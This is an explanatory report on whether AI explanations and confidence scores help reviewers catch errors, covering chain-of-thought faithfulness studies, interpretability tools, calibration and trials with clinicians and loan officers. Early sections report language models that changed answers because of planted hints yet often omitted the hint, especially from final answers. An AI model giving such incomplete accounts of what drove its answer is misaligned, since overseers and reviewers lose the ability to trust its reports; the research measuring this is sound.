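A language model can write the reasons for its answer itself, without a separate program. These reasons are usually fluent and sensible, so they are hard to judge by reading. Researchers instead change something in the question and check whether the model's behaviour matches the reasons it gave.

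Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight language models that write out their reasoning before answering. He asked the questions again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another said the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, so the hint had almost certainly influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint.

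On average, the reasoning did so in 69.7% of these cases, as judged by another language model. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Models mentioned a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, but an earlier answer attributed to them only 35.5% of the time. The second kind of influence is a concern for lenders and hospitals, whose files often contain someone's earlier opinion.

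These percentages depend a good deal on the method. When Young used a keyword search backed by a panel of three models, the average rose to 82.6%. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues had used the same kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was higher, at 74.8%, perhaps because his hints were more explicit. Both studies found that models often leave out something that changed their answer, but neither gives a rate that a bank could apply to its own system.

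Young's most useful finding for reviewers is that the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their working but in only 28.6% of their final answers, by a rough keyword count. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its working and never in its final answer. Young thinks the models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and nobody asked the models to list their influences. Either way, a reviewer who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

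### Whether stated reasons help to predict the next answer

Tests with hints check for one planted influence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated reasons help to predict what it will do with a similar case, which is closer to the officer's question. For *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, they gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, descriptions of real people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or a worker earned more than $50,000. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for someone who differed in at most two facts, once with the stated reasons and once without.

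The result is the share of the possible improvement that the reasons delivered:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with reasons}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If the predictions were right 70% of the time without the reasons and 80% with them, the gain would be 0.10/0.30, or about 33%. The reasons helped for all 18 models, with gains from 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that people benefit too, though the size of the effect depended on how the researchers created the similar cases.

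The reasons may still not describe what happened inside the model. Mayne and colleagues repeated the test with reasons written by a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own reasons and 31.7% with the other model's. In every family, another model's reasons provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The model's own reasons were consistently slightly more useful, so they do seem to contain some information about the model that another model can't supply. But a reviewer mostly learns how a sensible model would reason about such a case.

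The averages also don't show that between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. On the income questions, explanations misled the predictors more often when the new person had a different education or occupation, but not when the person differed in sex, race or age.

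### Counterfactuals from language models

A language model can also write its own counterfactual by changing a text just enough to change its answer. This kind of explanation is easy to check by giving the new text to the same model. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models struggled to make changes that were both small and effective. Without further instruction, they produced counterfactuals that changed the answer but were too drastic to reveal much. For example, a loan applicant learns very little from being told that an income of £200,000 would have secured the loan if £31,000 would have been enough.

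Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to explain their answers about film reviews and pairs of sentences by editing the text so that the answer would change. Each doubling in model size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in how often the edit changed the answer. When the researchers told the models to identify the reason for their answer before editing, the edits became smaller and more closely matched the words that people had marked as important. But they changed the answer less often, so the explanations looked better but were less faithful.

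Other studies give less consistent evidence on size. Young found almost no relationship between size and honesty about hints. Mayne and colleagues saw an improvement with size among smaller models but no clear trend among the leading commercial ones, and suggest that size stops mattering beyond a fairly modest level of ability. That would also fit Kalyvas and colleagues' result, because their smallest models had only about a billion parameters. If so, lenders and hospitals can't expect to solve the problem just by buying a larger model.

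### Looking inside the model

Because a model's stated reasons may be false, some tools examine its computation instead. Some use gradients to measure how strongly each part of the prompt affects the answer. Circuit tracers replace parts of the network with a stand-in whose pieces people can label, then diagram how those pieces influenced one another for one prompt. The stand-in doesn't copy the original perfectly, so the diagram always misses some of the computation.

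In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools help predict a model's decisions. They trained 720 small language models, each to follow a secret decision tree that used one to four of ten facts. They trained some models to state the true rule as their reason, some to state a false rule about unrelated facts, and the rest to give no reasons. They then gave GPT-5.1 ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, and asked it to infer the rule. GPT-4.1 used the inferred rule to predict the model's decisions in 90 new cases. The table gives the share it predicted correctly.

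| Extra information | Model trained without reasons | Model states true rule | Model states false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Stated reasons were the most helpful source of information when they were true, but slightly worse than no information when they were false, and a reviewer doesn't know which kind of model is in use. Relevance patching, which works backwards from the answer to score each fact, was less helpful than true reasons but gave about the same accuracy in all three groups. Circuit tracing didn't reliably help in any group.

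To find out why some tools worked and others didn't, Zhong and colleagues broke down the scores that several tools gave to each fact. With relevance patching, more than half of the variation in the scores depended on whether the model's rule used the fact. With the logit lens, which translates the network's intermediate states into words, only about 2% of the variation did, and the scores mostly reflected which fact was being scored. A tool can therefore accurately show what a model represents and still miss what the model uses to decide.

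Even the best results were modest. When the secret rule used four facts and the model gave no reasons, no tool raised prediction accuracy above 61%, and guessing would get about half right. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on the existing tools. After 78 attempts, it had gained one or two percentage points over relevance patching.

The models in this experiment had only two billion parameters, and their rules were artificial. Zhong and colleagues argue that real models should be harder to understand, so tools that fail here are unlikely to succeed elsewhere. That is plausible but not certain. The circuit tracer's labelled pieces came from earlier work on the original model, and they may have been a poor match for the secret rules it learned later. A tracer built for the finished model might do better, but a bank would have to build a new one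 every time it retrained the model.

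## Which errors a confidence score misses

A local explanation covers one case and reveals little about the others. Confidence scores have roughly the opposite weakness, because a lender can check them only on large groups of past cases, while a loan officer has to decide on one applicant.

### Right on average

Suppose a lender's model has given a confidence score of 0.9 to its outputs for 1,000 applicants, and 900 of those outputs were right, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. But 100 of the applicants were self-employed, and the model was right about only 40 of them. It was right about 860 of the other 900, or 95.6%. When an officer sees a score of 0.9 for a self-employed applicant, the model is therefore more likely to be wrong than right.

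As Tang and Chen (2026) point out in *OmniMed-Jev*, a single prediction is either right or wrong, so only a set of scores can be calibrated. Even the 40% is an average over the self-employed, who include people with ten years of accounts and people who started last month. The model may do much better on one group than on the other.

Calibrated scores also may not single out any errors, as the earlier example of scoring every output at 0.7 showed. If 800 of 1,000 borrowers repay, one perfectly calibrated model might give everyone a 0.8 probability of repaying. Another might give 800 borrowers a score of 0.9 and the other 200 a score of 0.4, with 720 of the first group and 80 of the second repaying.

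To tell such models apart, researchers often report the AUROC, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does. For the lender, this is the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who repays has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who defaults, with ties counting half. The first model gets 0.5, the same as guessing, and the second gets 0.75. When the score is confidence in an answer, the AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones in the same way.

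The best response to the subgroup problem is to calibrate each group separately. The self-employed applicants' scores then fall to 0.4, and everyone else's rise to about 0.96. With a threshold of 0.7, the lender sends the 100 self-employed applicants to a person, and the model's error rate on the cases it still decides falls from 10% to 4.4%. Shen's proof that recalibration can't improve deferral doesn't apply here, because it covers only corrections that keep the scores in the same order.

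Separate corrections stop working when groups overlap, as *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) notes about hospital risk scores. A diabetic patient over 70 would need one correction for age and another for diabetes. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires scores to be calibrated on every group in a large collection at once. In the usual procedure, which *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) describes, a program finds the group with the worst scores, corrects those scores, and repeats until every group is within a set tolerance.

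Someone still has to choose the collection of groups, and *Clustered Calibration* (2025) warns that the method may overlook groups that nobody chose. Including every group is rarely practical. Ten yes-or-no facts about an applicant define 1,024 complete combinations, or 59,049 groups if any fact can be left open. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a study of skin cancer detection, reports that methods of this kind typically need at least tens of thousands of cases. If the model got 8 of only 20 self-employed applicants right, its true success rate for that group could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%.

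Weighting each group's error by its size can also hide large errors in small groups. If a lender does this, the 50-point gap for the self-employed counts as only 5 points, because they make up a tenth of the cases. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports the unweighted error of the group with the largest error.

### Unfamiliar cases and changed conditions

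Softmax scores for the classes a model was trained on add up to 1 whatever the input. A network trained to distinguish pneumonia from healthy lungs will therefore also score an x-ray of a knee, and nothing in the formula prevents a high score. Scores can even rise as inputs become less like the training data. In logistic regression, the logit grows in proportion to the distance from the decision boundary. A loan applicant with a logit of 2.2 gets a score of 0.9, and one twice as far from the boundary gets almost 0.99, even if the lender has never had a similar customer.

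The usual remedy is shift detection, in which software compares each new case with the training data and sends unusual ones to a person. This should catch the knee. It won't catch a change that is missing from the recorded features, such as a job loss last week when the borrower's file contains last year's tax return. The model also gets some unusual cases right, so a strict detector can waste a lot of reviewers' time.

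Scores can also become inaccurate when the cases look the same as before. Suppose a recession doubles every borrower's odds of default. A borrower whose odds of repaying were 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9, now has odds of 4.5 to 1, a probability of 0.82, but the model still gives 0.9. A detector that monitors only the applications would miss this error.

Recalibrating on recent loans would fix this, because subtracting the same number from every logit lowers each score by the right amount. But recalibration requires the outcomes of those loans, which the lender learns late. Subtracting one number would also not be enough if the recession hurt restaurants but not pharmacies, because the applicants' order of risk would change too.

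The correction that a model's confidence scores need can differ greatly between sets of questions. In 2026 Shen fitted temperature scaling to the stated confidence of small language models on school science questions and on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on the science questions, which would change a stated confidence of 0.9 to 0.91. On TruthfulQA it was 8.94, which would change 0.9 to 0.56. A hospital that calibrated a model on routine questions could be badly misled by the model's scores on hard ones.

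### Shortcuts and wrong labels

Testing a model can't expose a shortcut that also works on the test data. Shen found that the correct answer came first in all 817 questions in the version of TruthfulQA he used. A model that always picked the first option with 100% confidence would have been perfectly accurate and calibrated. After Shen shuffled the options, the same rule was right 24.8% of the time.

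Recalibrating on more data from the same source would leave such a shortcut in place. Subgroup calibration can help. For the x-ray network that relied on the word "portable", a hospital could check the scores separately for portable and fixed machines, but someone would first have to suspect that the type of machine matters. Local explanations are useful for this, since heat maps led Lapuschkin's team to the source tag on the horse pictures.

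Wrong labels are harder to deal with, because the scores are tested against those same labels. Suppose 50 of 500 men and 50 of 500 women have a heart condition, and doctors record all of the men's cases but only 20 of the women's. A model that learns from these records gives men a 10% risk and women a 4% risk. Both scores are perfectly calibrated against the records, so calibrating women separately doesn't correct the underestimate. Models of reoffending have a related problem, since their data usually record arrests and omit crimes that didn't lead to one.

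The best reply is to have experts re-examine a random sample that includes people recorded as healthy, and then recalibrate on the corrected labels. This is expensive, and re-examining 100 of the 480 women without a recorded diagnosis would find only about six missed cases, too few to correct the scores of any smaller group. For some decisions, such as lending, it is impossible, because no expert can establish whether a refused applicant would have repaid. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* extends multicalibration to incomplete or indirect labels, but it still defines the true error on a sample with correct labels.

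### Scores that contradict the reviewer

Even if a lender avoids all of these problems, its scores may not align with the officer's own confidence. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved that perfectly calibrated scores can keep a rational reviewer from the best policy. They call a reviewer rational if, whenever she would approve an applicant given her own confidence and the model's score, she would also approve if either were higher.

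Their proof uses a small example with three levels of each. The table shows this example with numbers for a lender. The six combinations are equally common, and the entries are the shares of applicants who repay.

| Officer's own confidence | Model's score 0.4 | Model's score 0.5 | Model's score 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | | |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The scores are calibrated, so half of the applicants with a score of 0.5 repay. The officer's judgement is sensible too, since repayment rises from 20% to 50% to 60% as her confidence increases.

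If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy is to approve the three combinations at 80% and refuse the three at 20%, which is right 80% of the time. But among applicants with a score of 0.5, this means approving those in whom the officer has medium confidence and refusing those in whom she has high confidence. A rational officer wouldn't do that, so the best she can do is approve both groups, which is right 70% of the time. The officer alone or the model alone would be right 60% of the time. Something like this could happen if, among applicants with middling scores, the polished accounts that impress officers were a sign of fraud.

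The score of 0.5 is correct on average over the officer's opinions, but wrong for each of them. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore add a condition, which they call human-alignment. With $h$ for the officer's confidence, $b$ for the model's score and $Y=1$ for repayment, it requires

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid h,b)\le\Pr(Y=1\mid h',b')\quad\text{whenever } h\le h' \text{ and } b\le b'$$

The condition is that when both the officer and the model rate one applicant at least as highly as another, that applicant is at least as likely to repay. If this holds, some rational policy is as good as the best policy of any kind, and if it holds approximately, a rational policy can come close.

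Multicalibration can achieve this if the groups are the levels of the officer's own confidence. The officer first records her opinion, and the system then shows a score calibrated on past applicants for whom officers had the same level of confidence. In the table, every score becomes 0.2 or 0.8, and an officer who follows it makes the right decision 80% of the time. The lender needs enough past cases at each confidence level, with the officer's first opinion recorded for each case.

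In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested whether alignment matters in practice with a card game played by 703 people. Players saw some of the cards in a pile and guessed the colour of a card drawn from it. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI score and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards players saw. When their first guess was poor, players with better-aligned scores switched to the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points. Multicalibration reduced the worst violation of alignment from 0.20 to 0.12, but improved final guesses by only about 2 points. Alignment therefore seems to matter, but multicalibration has so far recovered only a small part of the benefit.

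*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that alignment also makes the best policy simpler. The reviewer needs only one cut-off score for each level of her own confidence, and she can learn these cut-offs from fewer cases. The analysis assumes that she learns the outcome whichever way she decides, but a loan officer doesn't find out whether an applicant she rejected would have repaid.

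### Stated confidence in language models

A language model's stated confidence can fail in all these ways and has another weakness because it is generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they do.

In October 2026, Lee reported a test of six models in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* Three people had written answers by hand to an exam question about happiness. The models had to match the answers to a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, and state their confidence. Guessing would get a third of the matches right. The first two columns of figures cover the plain version of the task, and the correlations also include versions with extra context.

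| Model | Matches right | Average stated confidence | Correlation of confidence with being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

Only Claude Fable 5 had higher confidence in its correct answers, and the difference was slight. For Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o, higher confidence went with more mistakes, so a rule that sent the least confident answers to a person would have kept the answers more likely to be wrong. In another case of the base-rate problem, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy but did not indicate which answers were right.

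Lee used the same three texts in 1,081 sessions and chose them because the teenager wrote formally and the oldest man wrote casually. Most of the models seem to have treated formal style as a sign of age, which may work better on ordinary texts. So the results show that stated confidence can fail completely in current models, but not how often it does.

Some models do much better on other questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would score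 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models on this test but had misleading confidence on Lee's, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another.

Difficulty explains some of the variation. Michael and colleagues asked models from 2024 and 2025 to guess a person's age at death and to state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the correct age. On the hardest version, which allowed one year either way, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. On easy questions they tended to be underconfident. The scores are therefore most inflated on the cases where a warning would be most useful to a reviewer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that models from six labs stated a confidence of 80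 or more for 120 of 167 wrong answers.

### Training, token probabilities and recalibration

One explanation is the way developers train the models. Suppose that answer A is right for 60% of questions of some kind and answer B for the rest. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, gives the best result when the model assigns A a probability $p$ of 0.6, because that maximises

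$$0.6\log p+0.4\log(1-p)$$

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and A is right in 60% of cases and B in the other 40%. Reinforcement learning gives the model a reward of 1 for each right answer. If the model chooses A with probability $p$, its expected reward is $0.6p+0.4(1-p)$, which is highest when $p=1$. The model therefore does best by always choosing A, and its probabilities no longer reflect the 40% of cases where A is wrong.

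Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make this argument in *Know When You're Wrong* and test it on Qwen3-4B, a small model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Further supervised fine-tuning reduced its calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. More reinforcement learning left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.809 and lowered the calibration error only to 0.135. These results are good evidence that fine-tuning can improve the scores, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning made them worse, because the experiment did not include a version of the model from before that stage. The scores were also based on token probabilities, which the model assigns to its possible answers, rather than on the confidence it states in words.

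Token probabilities are often a better signal than stated confidence. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. A score based on the probabilities for the first token of the answer had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.700 for stated confidence. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models. On questions in African languages, the calibration error was 0.561 with stated confidence and 0.429 with token probabilities, which is still far too unreliable to use. In English, the two were about equally well calibrated.

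Long answers cause another problem, because a token probability measures how likely the next piece of text is, given what the model has already written. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis beginning with "Ant". The model assigned a low probability to that first piece but high probabilities to the rest of the term once "Ant" was in place, so the average probability was 0.754.

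Some newer systems avoid this by returning a probability for each of a fixed list of options instead of writing text. In October 2026, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues compared 13 of these decision models in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. Of the answers given a probability of at least 0.90, 1.71% were wrong for the best model and 12.77% for the worst. The most accurate decision model got 89.08% of all the questions right, compared with 96.86% for the best text-writing model, so a hospital may have to accept less accurate answers to get more usable scores.

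Developers can also train a separate model to predict when a language model is wrong. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) did this for GPT-4.1 with a logistic regression. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the regression reached an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.632 for GPT-4.1's own estimate of whether its answer was true. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the gain was negligible (0.903 against 0.895).

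Recalibrating a model's stated confidence can greatly reduce its calibration error without making the scores useful for identifying mistakes. On the science questions, Shen used Platt scaling to reduce the calibration error of Gemma3-1B from 0.687 to 0.030. But the model got only 25.5% of the questions right, and its AUROC was 0.516, so the corrected scores reflected little more than its overall success rate. Gemma3-12B got 89.2% right, but its stated confidence was no better at picking out the mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.509.

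## Whether reviewers decide better with explanations and scores

A loan officer may catch a model's mistake despite a poor explanation and an inflated confidence score, or miss it even when both are good. To measure how much an explanation or a score helps, researchers compare how many mistakes people make on the same kind of decision with and without it.

### Better than the reviewer, or better than the model

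Whether AI help appears to improve decisions often depends on the comparison. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person lowered performance on average when the AI was better. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference to these results.

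*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Among cases with a given confidence score, the model is right on some share $m$ and the reviewer, working alone, on some share $r$. Her accuracy on these cases is $m$ if she always defers to the model when they disagree, and $r$ if she never does. The score can therefore help her do better than both the model and her own unaided judgment only if $r$ is larger than $m$ at some scores and smaller at others.

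In the earlier example, the model was right on 80 of the 100 outputs it scored at 0.9 and on 60 of the 100 it scored at 0.6. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time on both groups can follow the model on the first and her own judgement on the second. She then gets 150 of the 200 right, compared with 140 if she relied only on the model or only on herself. If she is right on only 55 of the second group, the score alone can't help her do better than following the model throughout, but an explanation might, by helping her identify which outputs to doubt.

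### Scores and explanations on the same task

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested both explanations and confidence scores. They recruited 72 people online to guess whether adults in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, using eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. Participants earned five cents for each right answer and lost two for each wrong one. After 20 practice cases, each person judged 40 more, first alone and then with the option of taking a model's answer. Half of the participants also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

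As intended, when the model was more than 80% confident, people who saw the score took its answer more often than people who didn't. Without scores, people took the model's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. But the scores did not make final answers more accurate. People working alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. The model was more accurate at every level of confidence, even the lowest, so $r$ never exceeded $m$, and no rule based on the score could have been more accurate than always following the model.

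Half of the participants worked with a model that didn't use marital status, and they knew they had this extra information. It made no significant difference, perhaps because the model was almost as accurate without it (83% against 84%). A loan officer who knows that an applicant lost a job last week has a bigger advantage over a model than these participants had.

In a second experiment, nine people saw SHAP values as coloured bars instead of a score. They were no more accurate than people with no aid, and no better at choosing when to follow the model. Nine people are far too few to rule out a moderate benefit, but the result has a plausible cause. Bars that almost cancel out indicate a doubtful prediction. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people without training didn't know this and only checked whether the longest bar made sense. The longest bar was often marital status, which looks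 like a sensible reason whether the model's confidence is high or low.

They contrast their result with a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, in which explanations did help people detect deception. The model there was right 87% of the time and unaided people were right 51% of the time, so anything that made people follow the model more would have raised their accuracy. The explanations made people more willing to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong.

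In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked the same question with university students and newer models. In their first experiment, 27 students did puzzles that involved picking the missing picture in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, again after seeing a model's answer, and then after seeing an explanation, which was either a heat map or a few written sentences. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the model's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence in their answers rose only after they saw the explanation, even though their accuracy did not improve at that step.

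A second experiment gave 100 students ten hard puzzles each, chosen so that the model was right on six of them. Students without help got 24.6% right. Groups that saw the model's answer, alone or with written reasons, a heat map or probabilities, got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and the differences among these groups could easily have been due to chance.

The third experiment had a very different result. Eighty students worked through ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with answers from ChatGPT-5, six of which were again correct.

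| Shown with the model's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Reasons written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Reasons written by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's written reasons raised students' accuracy by 24 points. About 16 points came from students following right answers more often, and the other 8 from correcting wrong ones more often. Reasons that were merely persuasive should have led students to correct fewer mistakes, so students seem to have used the text to check the answers. They still missed more than half of the model's mistakes. Probabilities had little chance to help because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. The study had 20 students in each group and ten hand-picked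 questions, so the effect may be larger or smaller on other material.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people who were good at the task. Teams drawn from 23 experienced trivia players agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two systems' answers would have scored 77.6%, so this is one of the cases where people and AI together did better than either alone.

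Confidence scores contributed little to that success. An observer noted from recordings why teams revised their answers, and 54.8% of the time they did so because the two systems agreed. Teams relied on a confidence score in 2.2% of revisions and were right in only 52.3% of those, though this covers few decisions. The two systems' scores were also not comparable. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The team correctly kept its own answer, nitrogen, which anyone can check by counting elements.

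Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams drop wrong answers 12% more often. But the explanations were not assigned at random, and a system may give better explanations on easier questions. Teams also improved with practice. When the systems disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end. Unlike loan officers, though, they learned the correct answers as they went.

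Even among experts, a team whose first answer was wrong failed to adopt one system's correct answer 64.5% of the time when the other system repeated the team's wrong answer.

### Heat maps and a biased model

Explanations ought to be most useful when a model is flawed, and a team led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan tested this in a trial published in 2023. As The Hospitalist reports, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They saw two cases without AI and six with it. The researchers used both a sound model and deliberately biased ones for the six cases. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps on the chest x-rays.

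| | Change from the 73% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Sound model, no heat map | +2.9 points |
| Sound model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

Without heat maps, the harm from the biased models was about four times as large as the benefit from the sound model. Heat maps reduced that harm by only about a fifth, and the researchers concluded that the maps seemed to have no effect on overreliance.

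University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The bias was meant to be easy to notice. The model's heat maps highlighted the bones, where low density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

The students who noticed the snow in the husky experiment had taken a machine learning course, and the researchers asked them how the classifier worked, whereas Jabbour's clinicians had to diagnose a patient. To benefit from the heat map, the clinicians had to understand that it showed what the model had used, realise that the model shouldn't have used bones, and then disregard a prediction they might otherwise have believed. Training may not be enough to fix this. Sánchez describes another trial in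 which wrong advice misled doctors trained in AI literacy.

Heat maps have also added little to reviewers' accuracy when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was too small to distinguish from chance.

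### Two studies of melanoma

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not which features in those parts mattered. Researchers in Heidelberg built a system that shows both for moles. It searches for features that dermatologists already use, such as white lines or black dots near the edge, then names those it finds and outlines them on the picture.

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested an explainable AI system with 116 clinicians. The clinicians' average accuracy was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the system's diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation as well. The gain from the explanation could easily have been chance, since 52 clinicians improved and 34 got worse. Trust in the system clearly rose, by about 18%, as did clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses,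 by about 12%. They also agreed with the system's wrong diagnoses a little more often (67.9% against 63%), though this may also have been chance.

In the last round, the system also showed how certain it was. The clinicians' average trust rating was 6.95 when it was confident and 6.96 when it was not, so they seem to have ignored its certainty when deciding how much to trust it.

A year later, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a gain. With an improved system, 76 dermatologists were right 79.9% of the time when they saw only its diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw its explanation, a difference unlikely to arise by chance alone. The researchers suggest that the result differed from the first study's because the new system was more accurate and showed only its most confident explanation, and because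 the dermatologists no longer had to rate their trust and confidence for every picture.

Each dermatologist judged 16 pictures, so the gain of 2.8 points is less than half a picture per dermatologist. The dermatologists also always saw the explanations after they had already diagnosed the same pictures. Some might have done better just from looking again, and no group looked twice without explanations. The researchers reply that doctors remember medical images poorly. That makes it less likely that the dermatologists recalled their earlier answers, but practice with the task could still have helped them.

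The first system was partly readable, because it diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two of the listed features. The second system predicted the diagnosis and the features separately, so the features it reported were not guaranteed to be the basis for its diagnosis. The dermatologists may have benefited anyway, because an outlined feature is worth looking at whether or not the model used it.

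### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

The largest reported benefit for professionals comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's output as a plain answer, as a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Compared with no help, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points. The plain answer raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither of these gains was significant.

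The fair comparison is between the reasoning and the plain answer, and radiologists were 7.2 points more accurate with the reasoning (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). But seeing the reasoning may not account for all of this difference, because asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned and 15 when it didn't, and one extra correct diagnosis could by itself raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to five points.

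When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, the group shown step-by-step reasoning still did better. They found no significant effect of the reasoning when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, but they point out that this method also discards the cases where help mattered most.

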